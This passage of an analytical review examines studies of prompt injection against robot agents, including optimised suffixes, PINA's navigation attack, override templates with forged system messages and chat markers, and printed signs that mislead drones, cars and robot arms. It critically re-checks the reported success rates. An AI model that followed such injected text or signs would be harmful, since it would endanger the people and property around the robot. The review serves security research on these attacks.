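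However, the driving and robot-arm tests counted an attack as a success only if it produced a valid but wrong decision. The study recorded a failure when an attack left a car without any decision, although that might satisfy an attacker who only wanted to stop the car. The results therefore support the argument about conflicts with the task for hijacking, but not for disruption.

The attacker in these tests also had access to the model's vision encoder and could alter the image file directly. When the researchers attacked commercial models without that access, the version that removes objects averaged 58%, but they tested only image descriptions, not driving.

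### Does transfer between models contradict specialisation?

If attacks have to be specialised for robots, it may seem odd that Lu and colleagues also claim high transferability for POEX. They optimised suffixes on three small open models and tried them on larger ones. For GPT-4-Turbo, they found:

| Suffix optimised on | Not refused | Executable harmful plan |
|---|---|---|
| No suffix | 11% | 10% |
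| Llama-3-8B | 41% | 16% |
| Mistral-7B | 58% | 23% |
| Vicuna-13B | 40% | 22% |
| Any of four suffixes | 80% | 36% |

The suffixes from single models raised the share of instructions that GPT-4-Turbo didn't refuse by 29 to 47 percentage points, but the share of executable plans by only 6 to 13 points. The suffixes optimised on Vicuna produced executable plans 79% of the time on Vicuna itself, compared with 22% on GPT-4-Turbo. The last row counts a success if any of the four suffixes works, so the attacker gets four tries. "High transferability" fairly describes how well the suffixes get past refusals, but overstates how well they produce plans that work.

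The paper probably overstates the improvement for another model, Mixtral-8x22B. It uses a baseline of 11% not refused and 7% executable, but these are the figures it gives elsewhere for the smaller Mistral-7B. For Mixtral, it earlier reports 41% and 26%. If those are the correct baseline figures, suffixes from single models raised the share of executable plans to between 33% and 46% from 26%, rather than from 7%.

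Even strong transfer between models would be compatible with the case for specialisation, because Lu and colleagues changed the model but kept the robot's tasks and functions the same. POEX fits its suffixes to those functions, so a suffix can be highly specialised and still work on several models that direct the same arm. In the RoboPAIR experiment on the Go2, researchers similarly optimised prompts offline against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, using the robot's system prompt, and then read them aloud to the robot. Both sets worked in all 35 trials, but they had been fitted to the Go2's functions from the start.

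Liu and colleagues likewise designed PINA to produce executable actions, not just compliant text. Attacks fitted to a robot's functions in this way may transfer poorly when those functions change. Researchers could test this by keeping the model and the harmful instruction the same but renaming the robot's functions. Neither POEX nor RoboPAIR included this test. A POEX suffix might do particularly badly in it, because the search rewarded output that begins with the old function names, which the robot would now reject.

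## Whether an attack on one robot agent works on another

In January 2026, Liu and colleagues posted a study of PINA, an attack they optimised on the indoor agent NavGPT and then tried on a second agent, which flies a drone outdoors. Wen, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *How Secure Are Large Language Models (LLMs) for Navigation in Urban Environments?*, had already attacked VELMA, an agent that follows directions through street-view images of real cities, though Liu and colleagues call their own study the first systematic investigation of prompt injection in navigation.

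VELMA picks one of five actions at each step: forward, left, right, turn around or stop. Wen and colleagues used a language model's gradients to build a suffix that makes the correct action less likely. (Their printed formula has the sign reversed, which would make the correct action more likely.) Suffixes built on one language model also misled versions of VELMA that ran on others, so the attack transferred between models, as the POEX suffixes did on the robot arm. PINA also tests transfer between agents.

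### How PINA scores an injection

The attacker in the PINA study wants the robot to miss its destination or take a worse route, and doesn't care where it ends up. The goal is therefore disruption, not hijacking. The attacker can't see inside the target, but can put text into its input and can build a simulator with a similar structure, similar formats and similar behaviour. The search takes place in this simulator, and each round has four steps:

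1. The simulated agent follows its directions with the injection in its input, and a program scores the damage to its routes.
2. The program keeps the injection if its damage score is the highest so far, and ends the search if the score passes a threshold.
3. Otherwise, a separate language model, Llama-2-7B, processes an instruction with and without the injection, and the program measures how much its predictions change.
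4. The program turns both scores into written advice, such as keeping influential words, replacing weak ones or reordering phrases, and rewrites the injection accordingly.

The damage score is a weighted sum of route length, navigation error, success rate, and quality indicators such as success weighted by path length (SPL). Liu and colleagues calculated it by running NavGPT, with GPT-3.5 as its underlying model, on 100 sets of directions from R2R, a dataset of indoor routes. They don't give the weights or explain how they combined metres with percentages.

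The second score has two parts. The first is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

KL = (1/L) Σₜ Σᵥ P_att(v) · log [P_att(v) / P_ori(v)]

Here t runs over the L positions in the text and v over the tokens that could appear at each position. P_ori and P_att are the model's probabilities for a token without and with the injection. The second part scores each position by adding the change in the highest token probability to the change in entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible tokens. Positions that score above a threshold are "key tokens". The final score is the average of the KL divergence and the mean key-token score.

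An invented example shows why it could help to have both measures. Suppose the model would write "left" with a probability of 80% and "right" with 20%. If an injection reverses these probabilities, the KL divergence is 0.83, but the token score is 0 because the highest probability and the spread are unchanged. If the injection makes both words equally likely, the KL divergence is only 0.22 and the token score is 0.49. The token score therefore detects that the model has become less certain, but not that a different word has become the more likely one.

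Only the damage score is specific to navigation. It covers the whole process from injected text to movement, so an injection that changes the model's reasoning but leaves the robot on its route scores badly. A kitchen robot would need a different damage score, since its task is not to follow a route. The second score compares only text predictions, so it could be calculated just as easily for a spam filter. It influences how injections are rewritten, but only the damage score is used to choose the best one.

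### Results on NavGPT and the drone

Liu and colleagues compared PINA with the four template families from the benchmark of text applications. The table gives the attack success rates (ASRs):

| Injection | NavGPT, GPT-3.5 | NavGPT, GPT-4 | Outdoor drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 25.0% | 0.0% | 62.5% |
| Escape characters | 37.5% | 12.5% | 75.9% |
| Context ignoring | 18.8% | 6.2% | 84.6% |
| Combined | 50.0% | 50.0% | 84.2% |
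| PINA | 75.0% | 75.0% | 100.0% |

Even the weakest template succeeded more often against the outdoor drone than the best did against NavGPT indoors, and PINA's lead over the best template shrank from 25 percentage points indoors to 15 outdoors. The headline average of 87.5% counts the indoor agent and the drone once each. Averaging all three columns gives 83.3%.

The drone agent comes from *Prompting Large Language Models for Aerial Navigation* (Balcı, Sarıgül and Ata, 2024). A language model receives a written task and generates code that flies a drone in AirSim, Microsoft's flight simulator. Balcı and colleagues tried several models on three test cases and concluded that such tasks remained challenging, but in the PINA study the drone flew without error when nobody attacked it. Liu and colleagues don't say which language model wrote the drone's code, so a more vulnerable model could account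 for some of the higher success rates outdoors.

The drone agent's design may also have made the templates more effective. NavGPT chooses a neighbouring position, looks around and chooses again, so it has a chance to recover from a bad choice. If the drone's model writes the code for the whole flight in one reply, an injection has to work only once. A model that writes programs on request is also similar to a coding assistant, the kind of software generic templates were made for.

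### When a mission counted as a failure

Because the drone flew perfectly in clean runs, Liu and colleagues counted any deviation caused by an injection as a complete failure, which is a lenient test of attack success. With the escape-character template, 75.9% of flights counted as failures, but the average SPL was 0.42. A flight that misses the goal scores 0 and no flight scores above 1, so at least 42% must have reached the goal, provided both figures cover the same flights. Only 24.1% of flights were not counted as failures, so at least 18% reached the goal and still counted as successful attacks.

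The combined template shows the same pattern, with an SPL of 0.26 although only 15.8% of flights avoided failure. PINA reduced SPL to 0.01. Its largest deviation from the planned route was 82, presumably in metres, compared with 20 to 34 for the templates. PINA's advantage outdoors is therefore probably greater than the gap between 84.6% and 100% suggests. The naive template had the lowest ASR of the five attacks but also the lowest SPL of the four templates, at 0.10, so the two measures rank the templates differently.

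The indoor results are hard to interpret because NavGPT usually fails even without an attack. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, it reached the destination for 16.67% of 216 instructions with GPT-3.5, and for 34% of a different set with GPT-4. The naive attack template scored 25% with GPT-3.5 and 0% with GPT-4, so the scoring could not have counted every missed destination as a successful attack.

Liu and colleagues avoid this with a threshold of five standard deviations of SPL, but they don't explain what the standard deviation refers to. It presumably refers to averages over many routes, because a threshold based on single routes would be impossible to reach. Most routes score 0 and a minority score around 0.8, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.3, and five times that is more than the whole scale. If the threshold does apply to averages, an ASR of 75% means that average performance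 fell sharply in three quarters of the tests, not that three quarters of the robots got lost.

The SPL figures don't depend on this threshold:

| Injection | SPL, GPT-3.5 | Reduction | SPL, GPT-4 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.30 | | 20.00 | |
| Combined | 10.00 | 30% | 9.55 | 52% |
| PINA | 3.56 | 75% | 5.63 | 72% |

The figures favour PINA on both models, but the paper doesn't give the number of routes behind them, which matters. Over 100 routes, a clean SPL of 14.30 out of 100 would mean at least 15 arrivals, and 3.56 would mean at least 4. Over 16 routes, the same figures could come from 3 arrivals and 1 arrival, respectively.

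The damage indoors also looks different from the damage outdoors. With GPT-3.5, PINA barely changed NavGPT's navigation error, which rose from 8.49 to 8.76. The average route under attack was 9.13 metres long, while Zhou and colleagues measured 12.18 metres in clean runs on their own sample, so some of the attacked robots may have stopped early. However, the two studies may not have tested the same version of NavGPT, because Liu and colleagues describe it as fine-tuned on R2R, whereas Zhou and colleagues used off-the-shelf models with no training on navigation.

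### Twelve out of sixteen

Liu and colleagues never state the number of trials, but their indoor success rates suggest 16 for each rate. All ten correspond to whole numbers out of 16, which are 4, 6, 3, 8 and 12 for GPT-3.5 and 0, 2, 1, 8 and 12 for GPT-4. The 68.80% success rate they report with a simple defence in place also fits 11 out of 16.

If it is right, PINA beat the combined template by 12 successes to 8 on each model, the same gap as in the earlier example with 16 trials per attack, where Fisher's exact test gave a p-value of 0.27. On GPT-3.5, PINA beat escape characters by 12 to 6 (p = 0.07) and the naive template by 12 to 4 (p = 0.01). On GPT-4, its lead over the three weaker templates is too large to plausibly be chance. There is therefore fairly good evidence that PINA beats older templates in general, but only weak evidence that it beats the best of them. Combining the results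 from both models gives 24 successes to 16, out of 32 trials each, and a p-value of about 0.07. Even that overstates the evidence if the same injections produced both sets of results.

Each template was probably tested on a different number of outdoor flights, because the smallest fractions that fit the outdoor rates have different denominators (5/8, 22/29, 11/13 and 16/19). Liu and colleagues say in the paper that their code is available, but in January 2026 their repository contained only a promise to release it once the paper was accepted.

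Liu and colleagues also removed parts of the second score to see how much they contributed. Lower SPL means more damage.

| Analysis of the surrogate's predictions | ASR | SPL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.25% | 6.12 |
| KL divergence only | 72.90% | 7.18 |
| Key tokens only | 72.90% | 5.76 |
| Both | 75.00% | 3.56 |

They conclude that the combination is essential, but the full analysis raised ASR by less than one success in 16. (69.25% doesn't fit 16 trials, so these rates may have a different basis.) SPL supports the conclusion more strongly, falling from 6.12 to 3.56 with both parts. However, KL divergence alone gave a higher SPL than no analysis, so some of these differences may be noise.

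Without any analysis of the surrogate's predictions, the attack kept about three quarters of its lead over the combined template. This fits the argument that attacks on robots need an objective that measures what the robot does. But the study didn't test PINA without the damage score. Repeatedly rewriting an injection and keeping the best version might help with almost any sensible score, so the results don't show how much of the benefit comes from measuring routes.

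### Shared measures as an explanation for transfer

Liu and colleagues attribute PINA's transfer to its damage score, which combines measures that many navigation systems share. This makes some sense, since combining several measures could favour text that disrupts route-following more broadly. An injection that scores well by exploiting one detail of NavGPT, such as how it labels positions, might do nothing to a drone.

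But the search ran every candidate injection only on NavGPT. An injection that relied on a detail of NavGPT could still have made the route longer and lowered the success rate, so combining more measures in the score would not have ruled it out. The same measures of damage can apply to two robots that are vulnerable to different words. To select for injections that work across agents, the search would have to test them on more than one agent.

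The templates also count against this explanation, because their success rates rose outdoors too, although nobody had optimised them on any measure of navigation. The combined template went from 50% on NavGPT with GPT-3.5 to 84.2% on the drone, a ratio of 1.7, compared with 1.3 for PINA. These increases suggest that the drone agent was easier to disrupt, or easier to count as disrupted, whatever the attack. They don't show that the template transfers better than PINA, because PINA's success rate couldn't have exceeded 100%. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, PINA and the combined template kept their full success rates, while the other three templates lost most of theirs.

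An experiment could test whether the shared measures explain the transfer by running the search twice, once with the damage score and once with a score for compliant text, and trying both sets of injections on the drone. If only the first set transferred, the shared measures would be a good explanation. It would also help to know whether the same injections worked on both NavGPT and the drone, but Liu and colleagues report only overall rates.

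PINA's transfer to GPT-4 is limited evidence that an injection optimised on GPT-3.5 would disrupt a robot directed by a recent model. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are both old models from the same company, and Dziemian and colleagues found that, in software agents, attacks made on vulnerable models rarely worked on robust ones.

### One robot with five different models

In the wheeled-robot experiments by Dorzhiev, the robot, its two zones and the system prompt stayed the same for all five models, and each model chose the correct zone in every clean run. His results therefore don't need the corrections that NavGPT's do. The table gives the success rates for three fixed templates, each with 100 runs per model:

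| Model | Parameters | Explicit override | Line break and forged system message | Forged chat-format markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3n | about 4 billion | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 7 billion | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B | 8 billion | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 70 billion | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | about 284 billion | 99% | 93% | 61% |

The smallest model and the 70-billion-parameter model followed every injection in every run. A researcher who tested only the explicit override on Llama-3-8B would conclude that generic injections fail on this robot, but one who used Llama-3.3-70B would conclude that they always work.

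Dorzhiev infers from this only that size alone doesn't make a model robust. There is only one model of each size, and the models differ in their developer and training. Their order by size is also debatable, because DeepSeek-V4-Flash uses only about 13 billion of its parameters at a time. By that count, it belongs between the 8-billion and 70-billion models, and vulnerability would then rise with size from Qwen upwards, from an average of 67% to 84% and then 100%. Five models are too few to establish a trend in either direction.

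His explanation for the two zeros is less convincing. He suggests that training taught these models to resist words such as "ignore" and "disregard", and that the other two templates avoid such words. But the template with forged chat markers also includes an instruction to disregard the task, and both models followed it every time. The markers may have made that instruction seem more authoritative. Or the attacker's command may have had less competition, because this template names the legitimate zone without a complete command to go there.

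Dorzhiev recommends at least 100 runs per attack, because five runs had overstated DeepSeek's 61%. This is good advice for mid-range results, but he set the models to pick their most probable output each time, so most runs were near-repeats, and 12 of the 15 combinations gave the same result in all 100 runs. His 95% interval for the 61% (51–71%) covers variation between repeats of one sentence, but not between different sentences of the same kind. In a separate test, a forged system message with a misspelt zone name never diverted Llama-3.3-70B in 30 runs, although the correctly spelt one in the table always did. Ten runs each of ten wordings would probably have been more informative than 100 runs of one.

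Some of the variation comes from slow replies rather than the model's judgement. For the 61% result, 15 of the 39 failures were replies that arrived after the eight-second limit. Excluding these, the success rate would be 61 out of 85, or 72%.

### Changing the sensor

The results in the table come from text sent directly to the software that handles object labels. Dorzhiev also tested other attack routes, but not on all five models. He tried spoken injections and false distance readings only on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with 30 runs per attack. In the camera test, a filter blocked the injections after text recognition, so the test did not measure how often injections read through the camera succeed against an undefended robot.

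The spoken versions of the three templates worked in 100%, 100% and 97% of runs, more often than the text versions did on the same model. Dorzhiev synthesised and transcribed each sentence only once and reused the transcript, so these rates measure how the model handled three particular transcripts, not how often speech recognition would preserve an injection in a noisy warehouse.

The false distance readings were a different kind of attack, in which an attacker on the robot's internal network sends false laser scans. Software on the robot divides the surroundings into eight sectors, describes each one in words as clear or close, and puts the description into the system prompt, so false scans produce false descriptions. A false obstacle ahead made the robot turn left, and false obstacles on all sides made it stop. It also stopped when seven sectors were described as close but the way ahead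 was described as clear. All three attacks succeeded in every run.

The first two reactions are what an owner would want if the readings were true. The 100% rate therefore shows that the model acted on its sensor readings and had no second source to check them against. The third reaction is more of a mistake, since the robot could have driven forward. None of these descriptions contains an instruction, and Dorzhiev calls the attack context poisoning to distinguish it from injections through the camera or microphone. He acknowledges that an attacker with this access could usually send movement commands directly. False scans would be harder to notice, because the robot's logs would show a sensible response to an obstacle.

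### The claim that generic injections fail on robots

Nagaraja and colleagues' claim that attackers usually need to optimise their text to make a model output commands a robot can execute is too strong as a general rule. Dorzhiev didn't optimise his templates for any model, and most of them worked almost every time. The four generic templates in the PINA study disrupted most of the drone flights, and some of the hand-written kitchen injections also worked well.

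Generic attack wordings did poorly on NavGPT with GPT-4, except for the combined template, and the public jailbreaks in the *BADROBOT* study did worse than a plain request. But Dorzhiev's results show that changing the model on the same robot can move a template's success rate from 0% to 100%. A low success rate on one robot with one model is therefore no evidence about robots in general.

All of these results, except possibly those for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, come from models that are no longer at the frontier. *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (Sun and Zhang, 2026) tested three recent OpenAI models, GPT-6-Astra, GPT-6-Sol and GPT-6.1-Terra, as coding agents that control a simulated robot arm. The agent sees the scene through a camera, writes code for the arm and can read files, web pages and emails. Sun and Zhang hid instructions in content the agent had to read for its task, such as an email, a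 supplier's update notice or the output of the arm's driver software.

These injections succeeded in 82% to 91% of cases. The percentages fit 11 cases, which would mean the models differed by at most one case. GPT-6-Astra's rate stayed in this range at three settings for how long it reasons before acting. With 11 cases, the 95% Wilson interval for the lower rate is 52–95%, so larger differences between the models could have gone unnoticed. All three models come from one developer and ran in the same software, Codex, so there was less reason to expect the variation that Dorzhiev found.

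Sun and Zhang wrote each injection for a specific case, and several depend on details of the robot. In one, a false statement about a joint makes the agent reduce the joint's permitted rotation from 320 to 40 degrees in a configuration file, which would restrict the arm in every later task. In another, the agent has the arm press a key on a computer where a dialogue box for installing malicious software is open. These attacks are adapted to the target even though no program optimised them. Sun and Zhang didn't try fixed templates on the same tasks, so the study can't show how much the adaptation helped.

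They also count an attack that changes the configuration as successful once the agent saves the change, whether or not the arm moves. They ran five tasks on a physical arm, but these tested risky or harmful requests from the user, and none contained an injection.

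## Instructions written into the physical scene

An attacker who can't reach a robot's files, network or task queue can still put up a sign. The robot's camera then has to capture the words, so P(read), the first factor in the four-stage product, may be far below 1. Earlier experiments mostly skipped this stage. Nagaraja and colleagues typed their notices into the list of observations, and Dorzhiev's camera images were clean, computer-generated strips of text.

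### Distance, angle and light

*Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models* (Ling, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks that used printed instructions against a small ground vehicle. The vehicle sent its camera images to a server, where a vision-language model chose an action such as moving forward, turning left or stopping. An attack counted as successful if the model's output contained a word the attacker had chosen. The table gives the range of attack success rates (ASRs) across six models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.2 90B.

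| Condition | Easy | Intermediate | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 1 metre: 81–99% | 3 metres: 50–89% | 5 metres: 5–36% |
| Viewing angle | 20°: 67–99% | 45°: 53–82% | 60°: 3–31% |
| Camera shake | smooth floor: 67–99% | paving: 64–82% | rough grass: 25–55% |
| Light | day: 61–100% | dusk: 62–98% | night: 55–97% |

The attack held up fairly well at a viewing angle of 45° but rarely worked at 60°, although Ling and colleagues call it highly robust to changes in viewpoint. Darkness made little difference.

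The attack succeeds less often from farther away because the text appears smaller in the image. In simulation, it succeeded 72–98% of the time when the object carrying the text filled 13% of the image, but 0–38% of the time when the object filled 3%.

Text that people can read easily may still be hard for a model to read. When the researchers rotated the text by 45° in simulation, ten volunteers gave it the top score for legibility, but the attack success rate fell to 34–65%. The surface can also matter. Llama 3.2 90B followed the instruction 60% of the time when it was on a paper bag and 5% when it was on a screen.

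Ling and colleagues didn't test occlusion, where an object hides part of the sign. A parked trolley could cover the words that state the attacker's goal and leave a harmless fragment, or cover a "not" and reverse the meaning.

### Driving towards a sign

A moving robot sees the same sign many times. Ling and colleagues recommend placing the text along the planned route, because the text grows in the image as the vehicle approaches. For GPT-4o, the ASR rose from 36% at 5 metres to 70%, 82%, 91% and 93% at 1 metre. If a vehicle drove straight at the sign and consulted the model at each of these distances, it would obey the sign at least once in 93% or more of runs, and in almost all runs if the readings were independent.

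Most signs, however, stand beside the path. Suppose one is 2 metres to the side and faces the approaching robot. When the robot is 5 metres short of passing the sign, its camera is 5.4 metres from the text and views it 22° from head-on. At 2 metres short, the distance is 2.8 metres and the angle is 45°. At 1 metre short, they are 2.2 metres and 63°. The text is too small at first and too oblique at the end, so the attack is most likely to work somewhere in between.

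The attacker's goal also affects how often the sign has to work. One successful reading may be enough to make a drone land on the wrong roof. A car that stops in front of a sign keeps it in view, so the sign can keep the car stopped. If the sign makes the car turn, the car may lose sight of it and can then replan without it.

### How CHAI chooses words and colours

Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, searched separately for what a sign should say and how it should look. Their attacker knows the robot's task and system prompt and can query the model, but has no access to its weights. The search maximises

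Σᵢ 1[ f(p, g(Iᵢ, π)) = yᵢ ]

Here p is the robot's own prompt, Iᵢ is one of several known images of the scene, and π is the sign's wording and appearance. The function g adds the sign to the image, f gives the model's output, and yᵢ is the decision the attacker wants. Each image for which the model makes that decision adds 1 to the total. The objective therefore measures the robot's decision, in line with the arguments about GCG and PAIR, and signs that work from several viewpoints score higher.

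The search has two stages:

1. An attacker model (GPT-4) receives the robot's prompt and proposes short commands. A program puts each one on a plain, high-contrast sign, tests it on the known images and returns the result to the attacker model. This produces a list of ten phrases.
2. A second program samples combinations of phrase and colours, keeps the ones that work best and samples more often from similar combinations. It needs only the model's outputs, so it works on commercial models.

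The paper's introduction also mentions font, size and placement. But Burbano and colleagues limited the optimisation to wording and colours to save queries.

The researchers attacked three agents. A drone making an emergency landing had to choose between an empty roof and a crowded one. CloudTrack, an aerial tracking system, had to decide whether a car belonged to a certain police department. DriveLM, a driving agent, had to choose an action from six camera images. Each agent ran on GPT-4o or on InternVL2.5 8B, an open model small enough to run on a robot's own computer. The researchers searched for attacks using one set of images and tested them on another.

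| Task and model | Unseen images, no sign | Images used in the search | Unseen images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landing, GPT-4o | 0.0% | 72.8% | 71.4% |
| Landing, InternVL | 21.9% | 66.4% | 52.2% |
| Tracking, GPT-4o | 0.0% | 92.0% | 91.0% |
| Tracking, InternVL | 15.0% | 92.5% | 66.5% |
| Driving, GPT-4o | 2.1% | 81.8% | 81.9% |
| Driving, InternVL | 33.1% | 54.7% | 51.3% |

The signs worked just as well on new images with GPT-4o, but their success rate fell by up to 26 percentage points with InternVL. Burbano and colleagues attribute the difference to GPT-4o's better text recognition.

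InternVL also often made the decision the attacker wanted when there was no sign. Correcting for this with the net-effect formula reduces its attack success rates on unseen images to 39% for landing, 61% for tracking and 27% for driving. The evidence of any effect in the driving test is weak, because the reported margins of error are about 15 points for the attack and 16 for the condition without a sign.

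On the images used in the search, CHAI did better than SceneTAP, an earlier method in which a language model plans the text and its position once for each image. With GPT-4o, SceneTAP succeeded 6% of the time on landing, 77% on tracking and 56% on driving.

### Whether wording or appearance matters more

Burbano and colleagues also tested the attack with each part of the search removed in turn. On the landing task with GPT-4o, the full attack had an ASR of 72.8%. The ASR was 25.5% with phrases from the list in plain colours, and 6.3% with a poor phrase in optimised colours. In all six combinations of task and model, removing the choice of wording lowered the ASR more than removing the choice of colours.

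Colour can still decide the outcome. In one driving example, two signs carried the same word in different colours, but GPT-4o kept the car stationary for one and drove on for the other. The researchers acknowledge in a UC Santa Cruz press statement, *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* (2026), that they don't fully understand why appearance matters. The 47-point gain on the landing task probably overstates the importance of appearance, because the plain-colour test used every phrase on the list, while the full attack could use the best one.

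Fitting a sign to a single camera view improves it only for that view. When the researchers optimised a separate landing sign for each image, the attack success rate on GPT-4o rose from 72.8% to 84.4%. On unseen images, these signs succeeded only 48.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for a sign optimised on several images.

Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also made the driving agent turn left. These were individual examples, and attack success in other languages seems to depend heavily on the model. Ling and colleagues found that GPT-4o's ASR fell from 95% in English to 87–88% in Chinese, French and Spanish, while GPT-4 Turbo's fell from 98% to 19–24%.

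Burbano and colleagues simulated rain with an image filter to test its effect. On GPT-4o, the landing rate stayed at about 72%, and the tracking rate fell from 91% to 80%. On InternVL, both rates rose by about 10 percentage points. Rain is unlikely to make a sign more persuasive, so differences of this size may be due to chance.

### The figures in the press

UC Santa Cruz reports attack success rates of up to 95.5% for aerial tracking, 81.8% for driverless cars and 68.1% for drone landing. These match an earlier version of *CHAI* (2025). The current version reports 92.0%, 81.8% and 72.8%, although its introduction still gives 95.5% for tracking. Conference slides by Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2026), also titled *CHAI*, give 92% as the highest rate.

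These press figures all come from GPT-4o and from images used in the search. GPT-4o did about as badly on new images, but the figures leave out the weaker results on InternVL.

The revision also lowered SceneTAP's reported rate for tracking with InternVL from 82.5% to 42.5%, which widened CHAI's lead from 10 percentage points to 50.

### From simulation to printed signs

In a closed-loop test, a simulated drone approached two roofs, one clear and one covered in debris. It always landed on the clear roof when there was no sign, but it landed among the debris in 92% of runs when that roof had a sign. The researchers replayed the same flight path each time, so the result covers only one pair of roofs and one approach.

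Burbano and colleagues made signs for a small robotic car in a university corridor. A second car blocked its way, and the attacker wanted the model to order the first car forward. They optimised the signs on photographs of the scene, printed them, and took new photographs with different lighting and positions.

| Position of the sign | GPT-4o | InternVL |
|---|---|---|
| No sign | 4.3% | 17.4% |
| On the other car | 87.8% | 54.3% |
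| Beside the route | 92.5% | 42.1% |

The signs clearly still worked when printed and under different lighting. But these rates appear to count the model's commands on photographs rather than collisions. For the condition without a sign, the researchers removed the objects that carried the signs. A blank or harmless sign in the same place would have been a better control because it would show whether the words caused the change.

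The vehicle tests by Ling and colleagues allow a rough comparison with simulation. These are GPT-4o's results:

| Test | Simulated street | Simulated interior | Physical vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation overall | 98% | 90% | 95% |
| Text viewed at 20° | 92% | 98% | 90% |
| Text viewed at 45° | 74% | 88% | 69% |
| Text viewed at 60° | 61% | 76% | 12% |

Under good conditions, simulation predicted the physical result well. At a 60° viewing angle, it greatly overestimated the attack's success against GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and both Gemini models. The scenes differed, and the simulated-street rates for different angles seem to come from question answering instead of navigation, so the change of task may explain part of the gap. Even so, a simulator that renders angled text too clearly would make environmental injections look more dangerous than they are.

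### Signs that answer the robot's question

Unlike an override phrase, which is an instruction to abandon the task, a sign can look like information that helps the model complete it. The landing drone had to find a safe roof, and the attacker's sign described the dangerous roof as safe. The tracking system had to find a car from a certain police department, and the attacker put the department's name on a civilian car. Neither sign contradicted the user's request or the model's role.

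GPT-4o's explanations in the corridor test support this account. The model recognised the other car and mentioned that moving forward could cause a collision, but then treated the sign as evidence that it was safe to proceed. The police label is a borderline case of prompt injection because it gives a false description rather than a command.

Burbano and colleagues didn't compare their signs with generic override phrases. The most direct evidence on wording, from Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues' *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper* (2026), seems at first to point the other way. They photographed a table with three coloured baskets, some plastic fruit and vegetables, and a printed note. The model had to choose an item and a basket for a robot arm. The correct answer was always to put a fruit in the blue basket. An attack succeeded if the model's choice matched the note's goal.

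The researchers wrote 20 notes in four categories and tested them with three scene layouts and three versions of the user's command, running ten trials for each combination. The table averages the results over the three commands.

| Kind of note | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary label for a basket or area | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| New sorting rule | 6.7% | 12.7% | 2.0% |
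| Order from a supposed authority | 72.2% | 70.0% | 10.7% |
| Direct contradiction of the command | 29.1% | 34.9% | 7.3% |
| All notes | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |

A harmless note wishing the reader a nice day never caused any of the outcomes the attackers wanted, so text on the table wasn't enough by itself to cause them.

The labels probably failed because they gave the model no reason to change its answer. The user had already named the blue basket, while the labels didn't name a basket by colour and all lay in the same place below the row of baskets. In CHAI, the signs were on or near the relevant object and addressed a question the model still had to answer. The sorting study therefore shows that a vague label can't override a specific command. A label attached to a basket might work better if the user hadn't specified a basket.

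The successful authority notes were also tailored to the scene. Each mentioned the baskets, and some gave a reason that made sense in the setting, such as a safety rule or a fault. Similarly, in the simulated kitchen, a safety notice with a plausible reason was one of the two most effective injections.

The user's wording also mattered. Notes with a new sorting rule never worked when the user simply named the blue basket. When the user gave a sorting rule in the command, the notes worked 20% of the time on GPT-4o, 38% on Gemini and 6% on Qwen. Samarakoon and colleagues suggest that an explicit rule gives the attacker something to rewrite.

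### Reading a note and obeying it

Few of the notes worked on all three models. An order, supposedly from the operator, to use another basket succeeded 80% of the time on average, and a plain ban on the blue basket succeeded 67% of the time. A note telling the robot to put the carrot in the red basket instead worked every time on Gemini with two of the commands, but never on GPT-4o or Qwen.

Samarakoon and colleagues also searched the models' written reasoning for references to the notes. In 99.9% of the 1,105 successful attacks, the model mentioned the note. They conclude that Qwen was more robust only because it paid less attention to the text, and that it always complied when it did mention a note. But they also report that Qwen mentioned and rejected the note in 20.2% of the failed attacks. Their percentages make it possible to separate the two effects:

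| Model | Mentions the note | Obeys it when mentioned | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35% | 77% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 58% | 29.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 24% | 21% | 5.0% |

By these figures, Qwen mentioned the notes somewhat less often than GPT-4o and followed far fewer of the ones it mentioned. The calculation is approximate because a keyword search can misclassify a response and a model can read a note without mentioning it.

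The study tested planning under favourable visual conditions, with the camera looking down at the table. The arm never carried out a plan. As in Dorzhiev's tests, the models gave their most probable answer each time, so the ten trials of each combination were probably nearly identical.

### An attack that ignores the user's request

Burbano and colleagues assume the attacker knows the robot's task. Ling and colleagues assume the attacker knows only public information, such as the system's name, and can't test anything on the target. They call their attack query-agnostic because it doesn't depend on what the user asked.

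A language model first writes about 100 candidate instructions that address the system by name. A program pastes each one into images of the scene at random positions and sizes, and Llama 3.2 11B, a vision-language model, tries to read it. The program scores each candidate by

L = −Σ log p(correct token | preceding tokens)

and averages the score over the images. A low L means that the reading model assigns a high probability to the right words. The program keeps the candidate with the lowest score, so it selects for legibility and not for any effect on the robot. In tests on ten models, candidates with lower scores did tend to have higher ASRs.

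Another program chooses where to put the text. It uses CLIP, an open vision model, to estimate which parts of the scene attract the most attention over time, and excludes places the attacker can't reach or legally use. In one physical test, attacks using the same object in three different places succeeded 70%, 82% and 87% of the time, with the highest rate where the estimated attention was highest.

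Ling and colleagues tested ten models on question answering, task planning and navigation. Most attack success rates were above 70%. On a simulated street, GPT-4o mini followed the written instructions in 20% of questions and 95% of navigation tasks. Claude 3.5 Haiku's attack success rates were only 16–35%, which the researchers think may be because it was worse at reading text in images. If so, the same weakness would also limit it in ordinary use, as with the web agents that were too weak to complete an attacker's task.

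The new attack did better than three earlier methods for placing misleading text in images, including SceneTAP, on all three models in the comparison. The older attacks lost much of their effect when the user's request changed, because their text depended on that request.

### Jailbreaks on a wall

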